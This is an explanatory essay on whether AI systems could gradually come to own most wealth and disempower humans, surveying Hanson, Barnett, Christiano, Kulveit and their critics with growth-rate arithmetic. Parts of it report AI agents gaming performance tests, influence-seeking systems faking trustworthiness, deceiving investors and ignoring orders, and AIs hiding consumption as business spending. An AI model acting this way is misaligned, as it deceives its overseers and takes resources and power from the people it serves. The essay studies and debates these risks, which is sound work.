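# How AI systems could come to own more than people without a revolution

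## What AI wealth means and how a share of wealth grows

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems might one day own assets, and those assets might grow faster than people's for decades. The human share of the world's wealth would then shrink without an uprising or a change of government. The economist Robin Hanson described this possibility in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an April 2023 essay in Quillette that argued against a proposed six-month moratorium on AI research. Most of the essay deals with other fears, including violent revolt, but Hanson briefly suggests that even without violence, the wealth of AIs "might gradually increase over time, relative to that held by humans".

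Hanson names four conditions that would make this plausible. AIs might be more patient than people, meaning that they discount future benefits less and so save more. They might also be more productive and better protected from theft. Finally, they might be close to the economy's key activities and make the key choices there, which could let them earn agency rents. When a principal (the party that delegates a task) cannot see what the agent (the party that carries it out) does or knows, the agent can keep some of the gains. An agency rent is whatever the agent earns this way above the least it would have accepted. Hanson expects the owners of AIs to limit such behaviour with incentives, as human managers already do with their employees.

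Most of this list is older than the essay. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, slides for a talk at a September 2018 conference on the economics of AI, the economist Anton Korinek (2018) separated the ways machines could gain command over resources within a system of property rights from the ways outside it. The first group covers what machines own at the start and what they accumulate through higher productivity or greater patience, and the second covers brute force and the extraction of rents through superior intelligence. Hanson instead treats agency rents as a normal feature of lawful business. Both descriptions fit some cases, because a manager's generous bonus and a manager's embezzlement each move money from owner to agent, but only the embezzlement is theft.

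### Three groups and two kinds of wealth

Hanson divides the world into three groups. Group A is the AIs. Group B is everyone who owns AIs or the things AIs need, such as hardware, energy, patents and land. Group C is everyone else, which today means almost everyone. If all three groups save at similar rates and suffer similar rates of theft, Hanson expects groups A and B to grow richer relative to group C as AIs become more capable. More capable AIs are worth more, and so are the scarce things they run on, but people who live on wages own little of either.

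This baseline does not determine how group A fares against group B. If AIs own nothing, their owners receive the whole gain, which increases inequality among people but does not reduce the wealth of people as a whole. AIs themselves become rich only if one or more of Hanson's four conditions holds.

AI-owned wealth means assets that an AI system controls and can spend on its own goals, in law or in practice. AI owners are the people and firms in group B. A person who buys shares in a chip maker is an AI owner, and the dividends are human wealth however much AI helped earn them. Human wealth is therefore the combined wealth of the people in groups B and C.

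An earlier set of slides, Korinek (2018), *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, shows how machines could earn a large share of income and own nothing. The model has humans, machines and one resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. In the steady state that supports the most people, each machine earns exactly what it adds to output and spends all of it on staying in operation. People collect their own wages and all the rent on the fixed resource. Korinek says this economy can be read as one where humans own everything, including the machines, or one where the machines are "emancipated but broke", and the flows of money are the same in both. In his worked example, the fixed resource takes a constant fraction of output. If that fraction were 30% and machines did nearly all the work, the machines would receive close to 70% of the value of output as pay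 and still own nothing, because they would spend it all on staying in operation.

An AI's subsistence wage is pay that just covers its hardware, power and upkeep. Hanson expects market wages for AIs to stay near that level because the number of AIs can grow so easily, so he thinks self-ownership alone would be worth little to them.

The words "in law or in practice" in the definition matter because one party can hold legal title to an asset while another controls it. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), a discussion of legal ties between people and AIs, notes that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can own assets. It also warns that the line between managing someone else's property and holding one's own can disappear quickly. Korinek sees a precedent in large technology companies, which accumulate wealth while their shareholders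 have very limited control over it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", human-owned corporate entities for AI agents. The owner of an A-corp could take all of its assets as dividends and wind it up. If the company is doing well, the owner might prefer to pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals. The dividends are human wealth, but whatever the AI may keep and spend as it likes is AI-owned wealth, even though a person owns the company.

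An AI may also take resources without permission. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by the Bank for International Settlements economist Pinter (2026), models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert part of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the intended work. The diverted capacity is close to an agency rent, but the agent in the baseline model uses it all and saves none, so even large rents of this sort would leave AI-owned wealth at zero.

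### The accounting

A group's wealth rises with what its assets earn and what its members receive in pay, and falls with what they spend and lose. Dividing each of these by the group's wealth gives a yearly growth rate:

$$g = r - c - l + \frac{w + a}{W}$$

Here *W* is the group's total wealth, and *r* is the return on assets, including rises in their price. *c* is the fraction of wealth spent each year, and *l* is the fraction lost each year to theft, taxes and expropriation, which is the taking of a group's property by force or by a change of law without compensation. *w* is yearly wages and *a* is yearly agency rents. *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (Blanchet, 2022) uses the same basic structure, labour income plus returns minus consumption, to study American households. The extra terms, *l* and *a*, are needed to cover Hanson's conditions.

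Each condition changes one of these terms. Patience lowers *c*, productivity raises *w*, protection from theft lowers *l*, and closeness to key decisions raises *a*. No condition corresponds to the return *r*, though an AI that was productive at picking investments would have a higher *r* rather than higher wages. Because the terms add up, no single condition is necessary, and a disadvantage in one can cancel an advantage in another. For example, AIs that saved twice as much as people could still fall behind if governments taxed them heavily enough.

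Blanchet estimates that between 1979 and 2019, labour income added 2.2% a year to the wealth of the richest 1% of Americans, income from capital added 4.5% and capital gains added 1.0%. Consumption reduced it by 11.8% a year, more than the other three combined. The wealth of a group with the same income that spent half as much would have grown 5.9 percentage points a year faster. These figures suggest that patience could make AIs' wealth grow much faster, if AIs turn out to have it.

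Those four numbers add up to a loss of 4.1% a year, but the wealth of the top 1% grew by 4.2% a year after inflation. The main reason is mobility, which added 9.0 points as people with new fortunes entered the top 1% and people whose wealth had fallen dropped out. Blanchet therefore warns against treating a slice of the wealth distribution as one person who lives forever. A similar warning applies to AIs. People don't become AIs, but assets can pass between people and AIs, as when someone leaves money to an AI or an owner shuts one down and takes back what it held. The formula leaves out these transfers, though a few large gifts could outweigh every other term while AI-owned wealth is tiny.

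Spending is also harder to define for an AI than for a household. Korinek notes that the resources a machine uses to maintain, improve and multiply itself can count as either consumption or investment. A workable rule is to count a purchase as saving if it leaves the AI with something it owns and could resell, such as a server, and to count other costs, such as electricity, as spending.

Unlike the other terms in the formula, the last one is divided by *W*, so a given income adds less to the growth rate as wealth rises. If an AI earns 10,000 dollars a year beyond its running costs, those earnings add 100 percentage points to its growth rate when it holds 10,000 dollars of assets, but only one point when it holds a million. Wages and rents therefore matter most at the beginning, and returns, spending and losses matter more later. Models of human wealth have the same property. In *A constraint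 on the dynamics of wealth concentration* (2022), inequality stabilises only when average labour income stays in proportion to average invested wealth. A subsistence wage adds nothing at any stage, because the AI spends all of it on running costs. An AI that starts with nothing has no defined growth rate, and its first dollar has to come from pay above subsistence, an agency rent or a transfer.

### From a growth gap to a share

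Write *A* for AI-owned wealth and *H* for human wealth. The growth gap, *G*, is the yearly growth rate of *A* minus that of *H*. If the gap is constant, the ratio between the two grows exponentially:

$$\frac{A_t}{H_t} = \frac{A_0}{H_0}\, e^{Gt}$$

Whatever lifts both growth rates equally, such as a general boom, drops out. A group's wealth share is its wealth divided by all wealth, so AIs hold half when the ratio reaches one. Starting from a share *s*, that takes

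$$T = \frac{1}{G}\,\ln\frac{1-s}{s}$$

years. The same pattern turns up in theoretical work on financial markets. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, study investors who compete in one asset market, with wages and differences in spending left out. When each investor sticks to a fixed rule, the logarithm of the ratio between two fortunes changes at a steady average rate, and an investor whose rule is better than all the others ends up with a share approaching the whole market. The size of the advantage affects only how long this takes. A small gap that lasts for ever has the same end point as a large one.

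If AIs start with 0.1% of all wealth, the logarithm in the formula is about 6.9. They then reach half of all wealth in about 345 years with a gap of 2 percentage points, 69 years with a gap of 10, and 23 years with a gap of 30. The other columns use the same formula.

| Growth gap (points a year) | Years to 1% | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 116 | 235 | 345 | 455 |
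| 10 | 23 | 47 | 69 | 91 |
| 30 | 8 | 16 | 23 | 30 |

With a ten-point gap, AIs need 47 years to reach a tenth of all wealth and only 22 more to reach half. For most of the first half-century, their holdings would seem unimportant. Starting with a tenth as much, 0.01%, adds only 23 years at that gap.

These figures assume continuous compounding. If AI-owned wealth grew by 33% from one year to the next and human wealth by 3%, AI systems would take 27 years to own half of all wealth, not 23. The figures also assume a constant gap between the two growth rates, which is a more serious simplification. A group that starts with 0.1% of wealth reaches half when the yearly gaps add up to 6.9, or 690 percentage points. If the gap were 30 points for ten years and then shrank to 2, this would take about 205 years. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how long an advantage lasts, as well as how big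 it is at first.

Human history offers a gap near the low end of the table. According to the World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* of its 2026 report, the richest 0.001% of people, fewer than 60,000 of them, held almost 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and hold over 6% today. Social Capital Partners, a Canadian non-profit, gives the figures as 3.8% and 6.1%. Put into the formula over thirty years, they imply a gap of about 1.7 points a year between this group and everyone else. At that pace the group would need roughly another 165 years to own half of everything. (Its membership changes, so part of the gap reflects new fortunes entering and not old ones growing.)

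A gap of 30 points is far outside that experience. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews the arguments that economic growth could accelerate greatly, defines "explosive" growth as more than 30% a year. Explosive growth would not by itself produce a 30-point gap, because if people owned most of the AIs and chips, human wealth would grow explosively too, and the gap could be small or even negative. The 23-year case requires AI-owned wealth to grow at roughly 30% a year while human wealth hardly grows.

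In Hanson's claim, "gradual" means without a violent seizure and implies very little about speed. He calls the most likely path for AI in general "mostly gradual (albeit rapid)", and he mentions a variant in which an economy dominated by AIs grows so fast that people now alive go through changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. The move from a thousandth of all wealth to half of it would take about 340 years with a two-point gap and about 23 years with a thirty-point gap.

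## The view that AI wealth will grow lawfully and people will still live well

Some writers accept that AIs may come to hold most of the world's wealth and don't think this would be a disaster. They expect it to happen through ordinary trade, with people becoming richer even as their share of wealth falls. Hanson has defended parts of this view since the 1990s. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has added a moral case for it.

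### Choosing a country to retire in

In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they wanted in the future. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots of low status. Experts he had met at a recent workshop were mostly happy with powerful robots, but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point, and he used a question about emigration to explain why.

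If you had to leave your country and choose another, you would want people you liked, a market for your skills, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence. You wouldn't look for a country whose people were weak and stupid, and you probably wouldn't compare surveys of national values. A retiree would want much the same things but care less about the market for their skills.

Hanson thinks that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, the best trading partners are robots that are capable and law-abiding. Later, people will have little labour to sell and will live on what they own, like retirees, so they will mostly need robots to respect property rights. If robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects people to have "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

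He does give values some weight. Neighbours who love the same hiking trails as you will crowd them, and those who share your taste in food make that food easier to buy. But he thinks these effects are small compared with those of peace and productivity.

Retirees are safe only if the law still protects them once they can't defend themselves. Hanson addressed this the next day in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*. The rest of society could kill today's retirees and take their savings, but it doesn't. Organising such an attack would be costly, and a successful one would make the next easier, so the attackers would have to worry about becoming victims themselves. Retirees also have friends, relatives and business partners among the people who would have to attack them. (Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, also argues that AIs would spare human property for fear of being next.)

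Hanson observes that violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore recommends letting digital minds live, work and trade among people, and warns against taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. But the argument is weaker if AIs eventually trade almost entirely with each other, because few of them will then have ties to people that an attack would disrupt.

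Hanson's first Quillette essay cites the past century as evidence that law can survive great change, because he says most change in that time has been lawful and peaceful. The same period includes the Second World War and the seizure of private property by several communist governments. These events don't contradict a claim about most change, but that claim is little comfort to people who lose everything in the exceptions.

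### Comfortable without being in charge

People can become much richer while their share of wealth collapses. With the ten-point growth gap used earlier, AIs take 91 years to go from 0.1% of all wealth to 90%. If human wealth grew by 5% a year over that time, it would become about 95 times as large. Whether people could then buy 95 times as much depends on the prices of land, energy and anything else that AIs also want.

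Hanson (2016) suggests in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* that once robots do nearly all jobs, the economy might double roughly every month, compared with every fifteen years now. People would live on shares, patents and property, whose value should grow about as fast as the economy. An investor who kept pace would be 4,096 times richer after a year, but someone who started without assets would still have none. Hanson says people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

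In his Quillette essay, Hanson repeats this warning for a sudden transition. A local tax on AI might not fund a basic income everywhere, since the new economy could be concentrated in a few places. He prefers insurance backed by a global portfolio of the assets that AIs need, which would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs. The comfortable retirement he describes therefore depends on preparations that most people haven't made.

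Even well-off people might no longer have a central role in running civilisation. Hanson says many critics find this unacceptable, even if AIs earned their positions fairly under the rules that now decide which people run things.

### Binding later generations by contract

The philosopher David Chalmers wanted a different kind of protection, ideally a proof that an AI and every system it went on to build would always have benign values. Hanson replied in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012) that Chalmers was describing ordinary conflicts between generations, which societies already have tools to handle.

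Overlapping generations compete for resources. People deal with this by saving while they are productive and relying on younger people to honour their claims later. Rich countries mostly honour these claims, though crime, fraud, taxes and inflation reduce what savers receive.

Older generations also want younger ones to preserve their religion, customs or moral norms, and Hanson suggests paying the young to do so through bequests with conditions attached. Such payments could become enormous, since a bequest earning 3% a year after inflation grows about 370-fold in two centuries. But the law enforces few of these conditions, because people dislike letting the dead control the living.

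Hanson proposes strong and consistent enforcement of both retirement and bequest contracts. If the practice became entrenched, later generations would hesitate to break it, for fear of damaging all the other arrangements that depend on contracts. He concedes in *Chalmers Reply #2* that this might not work in every scenario, but he considers it much easier and safer than trying to guarantee the values of all future AIs. The proposal is stronger for savings than for values, because protecting savings extends what courts already do, while protecting values requires them to enforce terms they now mostly reject.

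Chalmers objected that because AIs would be so much more powerful than people, people might have too little to offer them, and AIs might have little reason to respect human law. Hanson answers in *When Is “Soon”?* that power differs this much only between distant generations. Each generation overlaps with the next, which has roughly comparable power, so the two can bargain. He thinks this could still work even if the next 300 years brought as much change as the last 100,000, provided the change was gradual and no single machine suddenly took over.

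Human lives would not speed up with everything else, though. At that rate, a person who lived for 80 years would see about 27,000 years of change, and would spend much of their life depending on minds many generations removed from their own. Hanson considers a similar case, in which a few people from each generation have their brains preserved and revived over the next thousand generations. He asks whether their presence would make conflict unmanageable, but doesn't show that it wouldn't. He sounded less confident by 2023, when he wrote in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that hopes of a peaceful retirement were "far from assured" if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years do now.

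### Barnett's moral argument

Barnett asks whether a smaller human share would be bad. He defines "peaceful human disempowerment" as a decline in humanity's dominance without major violence, catastrophe or the destruction of humanity. People would lose much of their relative wealth, prestige and decision-making authority, but would share the world with AIs on terms that benefited both. Barnett would not call it peaceful if AIs stole everything people owned or heated the atmosphere until people could no longer survive.

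Barnett includes mutual benefit in the definition, so he needs a separate reason to expect it. He borrows a comparison with the landowning aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution. They lost their dominance, but many grew richer by investing in industry, and most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. One reader objected that the classes who overtook the aristocrats earned wages to do it, whereas AIs would probably earn only subsistence pay and people would start with all the wealth. Barnett replied that AIs might earn more than subsistence until they saturated the labour market, or for longer if regulation limited their numbers. If the reader is right, the comparison fails in people's favour, because they would keep the dominance that the aristocrats lost.

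Barnett's moral argument starts from the principle that what a mind is made of should not decide its legal freedoms. We let children grow up, gain adult rights and use them to become powerful. If an AI has the mental capacities we consider sufficient in a person, Barnett sees no good reason to deny it the same chance merely because it isn't biological. On this view, a rising AI share of wealth resembles the usual transfer of influence from parents to children.

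Children usually grow up to care about things their parents can recognise as worthwhile, while an AI might want only to make paperclips. Barnett thinks advanced AIs are more likely to develop rich and varied preferences. He also expects them to have morally important experiences, since consciousness seems widespread among animals and may arise in any system that has to perceive and plan as they do. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, which gives moral weight to any being with meaningful preferences, so he thinks an AI could matter morally even if it didn't feel pleasure and pain as people do. These are his judgements about systems that don't exist yet. If they are wrong, the comparison with children fails, and wealth would pass from people to machines that can't benefit from it.

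Barnett supports this point with a hypothetical case in which parents genetically engineer children to serve them, give them no independent rights beyond protection from abuse, and forcibly rewrite any preference they dislike. He expects most people to be horrified, and thinks much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AIs act as people intend, follows the same logic. He would still extend freedoms gradually and restrict unsafe systems, because people know far less about how AIs behave than about how children do. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also favour legal rights for AIs, but for strategic reasons, because they think regular trade would make peace the better choice for both sides.

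### A prediction, a welfare claim and a moral claim

The view combines three claims:

- **Prediction:** AI-owned wealth will grow relative to human wealth by lawful means.
- **Welfare claim:** people will live well in absolute terms.
- **Moral claim:** the shift is fair if AIs earn their gains under the same rules as everyone else.

People can expect a gradual shift and still fear the result. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* describes how small advances in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, and treats this as a threat to humanity's existence. The critics Hanson mentions could even accept that people would be comfortable and still think it wrong for AIs to run civilisation.

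The welfare claim could also be true if the prediction were false, because people as a whole could become extremely rich while AIs owned nothing.

The moral claim doesn't depend on the other two. Someone could believe that AIs deserve whatever they earn under common rules and still expect them to earn almost nothing. Barnett grants that a person could share his moral concerns and still want AIs under strict control, if they expected AIs to seize power otherwise. Fair rules also don't guarantee that people will live well, since a worker with no savings could lose every job to a cheaper AI without anyone breaking a rule.

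### Grace on values that include people

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, objected that Hanson's comparison with emigration uses the wrong idea of shared values. Hanson is right that it matters little whether a neighbour likes the same food as you. But people who want AIs to have human values are hoping for something closer to a neighbour who wants *you* to eat well. An economy whose most powerful members wanted people to flourish would, in principle, serve people far better than one that merely traded with them.

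Yet Grace agrees with Hanson that law deserves more attention in practice. It is hard to predict what an agent much smarter than you will do, so it is hard to tell from its behaviour whether it has the values its makers promised. It is easier to check whether it follows simple rules. Governments already control companies this way. An inspector can find out whether a firm gives its workers toilet breaks, but can hardly judge whether its policy on breaks is the best one by everyone's values. Most people would also have no part in choosing an AI's values and would have to trust whoever built it.

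Grace makes an exception for a single AI that quickly becomes powerful enough to control everything, in which case its values probably matter most. Her preference for law assumes that AIs improve in steps and that, for a long time, none outgrows the rest of society. A slow rise in AI wealth fits that assumption at first, but the assumption becomes less secure as AIs gain enough resources to influence who writes and enforces the rules.

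### Carlsmith on prejudice against AIs

Hanson also accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as a dangerous outsider because it is different. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that AIs are humanity's descendants because people now pass on most of what shapes behaviour through culture, and they are giving AIs many features of that culture, including art, friendship, markets and law. He compares fearing AIs to refusing to let anyone leave Earth in case their descendants become more powerful than those who stayed behind.

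The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers this charge in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He takes it to mean that people fear future AIs more than future humans without good reason, since AIs would be no more likely to kill, steal or create a worthless future. Carlsmith replies that even the most worried writers, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, generally care about the welfare of conscious AIs and don't object to minds made of silicon. He also argues that some differences justify fear, since it isn't prejudice to want to keep someone who likes to murder people away from power.

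Hanson expects AIs to think roughly like people because they will have to fill roles designed for people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson infers humanlike values from this too quickly, since a system could do a job well and have quite different values. He also thinks Hanson takes for granted that legal and social incentives will still protect people when AIs hold most of the hard power. This doubt applies to the retirement argument even if nobody is prejudiced.

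One reader thought Carlsmith had overlooked Hanson's further argument that AIs need not form a united group. Smart people, for example, could band together against everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a single side. Another reader doubted that disunity would help much, because unless many AIs were reliably aligned with people, the outcome might be much the same without a formal alliance.

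Carlsmith finds one of Hanson's points uncomfortable. Human values have changed greatly over time and will probably keep changing, so our biological descendants might also create a world we would dislike. Hanson takes this as a reason to stop singling out AIs. Carlsmith observes that it could equally be a reason to control future people more, which he is reluctant to endorse. He also notes that almost any generation would be glad to have the values it ended up with, even one that wanted to maximise suffering. So rather than ask whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values, he thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves, after careful reflection, would have been glad to leave us free.

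## The view that a shrinking human share is itself the harm

Hanson and Barnett can accept a future in which people lose their central role, as long as they live well and nobody robs them. Other writers think losing this role would itself be the catastrophe. They grant that AIs might break few laws and that people might grow richer for decades. They object that people would permanently lose the ability to change the direction of their civilisation.

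### Getting what you can measure

The best-known early version is *What failure looks like*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Christiano argues that machine learning makes persuasion far more powerful but does much less for people's understanding. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the result.

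Societies already rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about, such as profit for value to customers and reported crime for safety. These work tolerably until people pursue them too hard. Then the easiest way to raise profits may be to manipulate customers and capture regulators, and the easiest way to cut reported crime may be to suppress complaints. For a while, people can notice this and choose better proxies. Christiano thinks that fixing the proxies will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and that people will hand the job to machines that pursue some other measurable target.

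Investors in this scenario still own shares in increasingly profitable companies. When they try to use the profits to change the world, their AI advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. If the advisers spend the money on their own goals, the wealth is in practice theirs, even though the investors still legally own the shares. But if the advisers only maximise the investors' reported satisfaction, humans have lost influence without any AI becoming rich.

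Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, has objected that societies have used more proxies and pursued them harder since the Industrial Revolution, yet life has kept improving. Christiano also expects real improvement at first. In *What failure looks like*, people get richer for a time, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Decades of improvement would fit both views, so the scenario is hard to test while there is still time to act on the result.

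### Systems that seek influence

Christiano also describes a worse possibility, in which training produces AI systems that seek influence. Training tries many ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. A system that sought influence and understood its situation would score well, because performing well would earn it more responsibility. If developers reward systems for seeming trustworthy, the systems may learn to seem trustworthy without being so.

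Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. One reason for hope is that developers change systems gradually, so they might instil roughly the right goals before any system is sophisticated enough to fake them.

Influence-seeking systems would begin by making themselves useful, for example by earning money or giving sensible advice. They would have a reason to stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. There might also be no visible disaster, and military leaders could find that automated forces ignore an order. Christiano thinks similar "bloodless revolutions" could happen if these systems act legally or rely on deception.

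Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, thinks descriptions like this mislead readers into picturing a world without robot armies. He expects that any army that mattered by then would be robotic and that people couldn't defeat it even if they united, so the shift would be peaceful partly because resistance would be hopeless.

### Richer people with a smaller say

Two researchers later asked Christiano whether his scenario required AIs to earn exceptionally large agency rents, as Hanson had claimed. He said it didn't, because ordinary rents could be enough if AIs used them to build up influence over a long period. Humanity might be richer and still lose something important, because people also care about their share of influence over the future.

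The researchers weren't sure why the fraction should matter, but suggested that influence is zero-sum and resources are finite. This is true of some goods: a growing economy can produce ten times as much bread, but it can't make the same stretch of coast both a port and a nature reserve. If AIs held 90% of all wealth, they could outbid all people combined with little more than a ninth of their assets, even if people had become 95 times richer.

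How bad a shrinking human share is depends on what AIs want. If they also wanted to keep the nature reserve, people would lose little by being outbid for it. Barnett's comparison with children assumes that AIs will want things worth having, though not necessarily what people want. Christiano's scenario assumes that efforts to align AIs have failed.

### How the economy, the state and culture could drift together

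*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if AI never makes a sudden leap in ability and no AI plots against them. It starts from the claim that large institutions serve people for two reasons. *Position*, the paper's conference version, separates explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit pressure that comes from needing people. A government that drives away its workers and soldiers becomes poor and weak, so it has a reason to treat them tolerably even when they can't vote it out.

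AI could remove that reason in stages. Companies replace workers with cheaper AIs, then let AIs make business decisions because rivals that do so move faster. Most people lose their wages, along with the power to strike or quit.

Governments then depend less on their citizens. They can tax automated companies instead of wages, and use machines as officials, police and soldiers. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, called liberal democracy a historical aberration. He thinks it spread because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. Elections might continue after that need disappeared, but a government that ignored the results would lose much less than it would now.

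Societies have so far had to keep people alive and productive, which has limited how harmful their dominant cultural ideas could be. If machines do the work and produce most of what people read and watch, ideas that are bad for people can spread without making a society poorer or weaker. One such idea might be that people should hand power to AIs as quickly as possible.

Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. People without wages have less money to spend on political campaigns, and a government that needs them less has less reason to protect their incomes. People who live only on savings can't earn back what they lose, as workers can today, so they need the state to protect their property when it needs them less. Voters would also be less likely to object if people came to admire AI rule.

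### Which steps need AIs to own anything

Most of this could happen while AIs owned nothing and the human share of wealth stayed at 100%. A company can dismiss its workers, a state can stop relying on its citizens, and machine-made culture can change what people value, even if human shareholders collect every dividend.

AIs would need their own wealth to change what the economy produces by spending as consumers, to fund political campaigns for their own ends, or to buy land and energy for themselves that people also want. An AI on a subsistence wage has nothing left over for any of this. Tom Davidson, a critic of the paper, argues that if people control all disposable income, the economy will make chips only to the extent that they help produce what people want. A defender replied that AIs could disguise consumption as business spending. Korinek noted this difficulty too. AIs might therefore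 direct a large part of the economy while their recorded wealth stayed near zero.

Kulveit also doubts that formal ownership guarantees control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. AIs could likewise end up deciding how to use assets that people own on paper.

### The landed aristocracy

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks people would lose their share even if they began with all the capital and the law protected it. Like Barnett, he compares them to Europe's landed aristocrats, but he focuses on why the aristocrats lost their dominance. They began with most of the capital and control of politics, and were well placed to make the large investments industry needed. Many kept their land, often without violence, but within one or two centuries the wealth created in factories, mines and railways had outgrown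 it.

He explains this partly by what landlords knew. A farm's yield was fairly predictable, so a landlord could set a rent that took almost everything a tenant produced above bare survival. The landlord couldn't do the same to a factory owner, who knew far better what the site was worth. Because landlords competed for tenants, the factory owner paid the market rent and kept the rest.

Buying a share of everything would solve the problem, but Millidge thinks this is very hard during a technological revolution. Much of the growth comes from new firms that outsiders can't identify or buy into. Some need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the gains. Even successful investors may have little control over managers who know the business better than they do.

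Millidge concludes that existing owners must capture all new value to keep their share, and that even a leak of 1% will eventually dilute them. A simple model shows how much the size of the leak matters. Suppose existing owners start with everything, and newcomers take a fraction *λ* of the growth that would otherwise have gone to those owners. After the economy has doubled *n* times, the original owners hold

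$$s_n = \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^n$$

of all wealth. With a leak of 50%, they hold less than 6% after ten doublings, although they are about 58 times richer than at the start. With a leak of 1%, they still hold 95%. Their share wouldn't fall to half until the economy had doubled 138 times and was more than 10⁴¹ times its original size, which is not a realistic prospect. Millidge is right that any constant leak eventually wins, but only a large one matters in practice. He thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today. If he is right, the dilution would be fast.

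That figure doesn't show who receives the rest. In the Industrial Revolution it went to other people, the industrialists who owned the factories and kept the profits. The comparison supports a fall in humanity's share only if AIs take the industrialists' place. To do that, AIs would have to be able to hold assets and, as Barnett's critic pointed out, earn more than subsistence. If the gains go to the human founders of AI companies, many people may lose out, but humanity's share doesn't change.

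The comparison also assumes that owners can't get help as good as their rivals'. One reader imagined aristocrats who owned some fraction of all capital and had the same fraction of industrialists and workers completely devoted to enriching them. Those aristocrats would probably have kept their position, and people with loyal, highly capable AIs would be in a similar situation.

The argument also depends on history having been more peaceful than it was. A reader responded to Kulveit's example of the monarchy by pointing out that English kings gave up power after a civil war, an execution and a revolution, and that later monarchs also knew that Louis XVI of France had been executed. Monarchs who gave up power peacefully may have done so because of this earlier violence.

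Millidge expects most people to live better during the transition, which he thinks could take decades or centuries. He also expects their political power to outlast their economic power. To keep humans in control in the long run, he would prevent AIs from forming independent populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially.

### Whether aligned AIs would prevent it

The main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that it underestimates what people could do with AIs that are on their side. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued this in the online discussion of the paper. If developers can align each AI with its designers' intentions at little extra cost, people can ask their AIs whether a proposed arrangement would leave them powerless. Shareholders and officials wouldn't need to be wise or public-spirited to reject one that would, because they would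 want to keep their own power. Greenblatt expects that some people would then hold most of the power, perhaps divided very unequally.

Part of his case rests on the "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that people with aligned AIs can copy whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence, so each side roughly keeps its starting share. Christiano, who has defended a version of it, gives an example where unaligned AIs hold 1% of resources and people hold 99%. If the AIs spend everything on shaping the distant future and people spend only a tenth of what they have, the AIs end up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano considers this a one-time loss, and a majority could reverse some of it by taxing savers. His 2019 scenario differs because the people in it have no aligned AIs to help them copy those strategies.

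Defenders of the paper replied that an honest AI adviser may be able to point out a trap but not get its owner out of it. Steven Byrnes, another participant, imagined a treaty to stop countries from competing to weaken their oversight of AI. If half the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate it and the other half refuse to take part, the competition continues. Defenders also argued that a company that spends days consulting people may lose to one whose AIs settle the matter in seconds.

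Kulveit replied that most AIs will serve institutions. A ministry's AI would pursue the ministry's interests, which can differ from those of both the minister and the public. He thinks prime ministers and chief executives already serve their organisations at least as much as they direct them. Greenblatt answered that coordination failures mostly waste resources or move power from some people to others, and don't explain how humanity as a whole would lose power. However, he accepted that the danger could be existential if political infighting left AIs aligned to some arbitrary goal that conflicted with humanity's interests.

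Much of this dispute is about whom an AI obeys. Greenblatt's argument is strong when the AI answers to a particular person, who has every reason to protect their own position, but weaker when the AI answers to an organisation that no individual really controls.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Davidson praises the paper's point about culture but thinks the convincing versions of its argument depend on either misaligned AIs or a few people seizing power. He also questions whether handing decisions to AIs is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent. He suggests that aligned AIs could increase people's effective control by handling problems that people can't.

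One defender replied that people might give power away knowingly. A ruler or business owner might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI do as it pleased with everything afterwards. Others might have to make the same bargain to keep up. Davidson thought this still involved misalignment, because the owner could have left everything to an AI that represented their interests. But if an owner doesn't care what happens after that century, an AI could inherit a fortune lawfully and without deceiving anyone.

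### Whether people would let it happen

Davidson also asks why society couldn't deal with these problems as they appear. A coup may succeed before anyone has time to react, but a slow loss of influence should leave years to change course. But Christiano had argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that delegation could become impossible to undo. Once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, he said, they have no other way to get it done, and the AIs are powerful enough to stop them from trying. So the time to change course depends on how soon people become dependent, which may be long before AIs own much.

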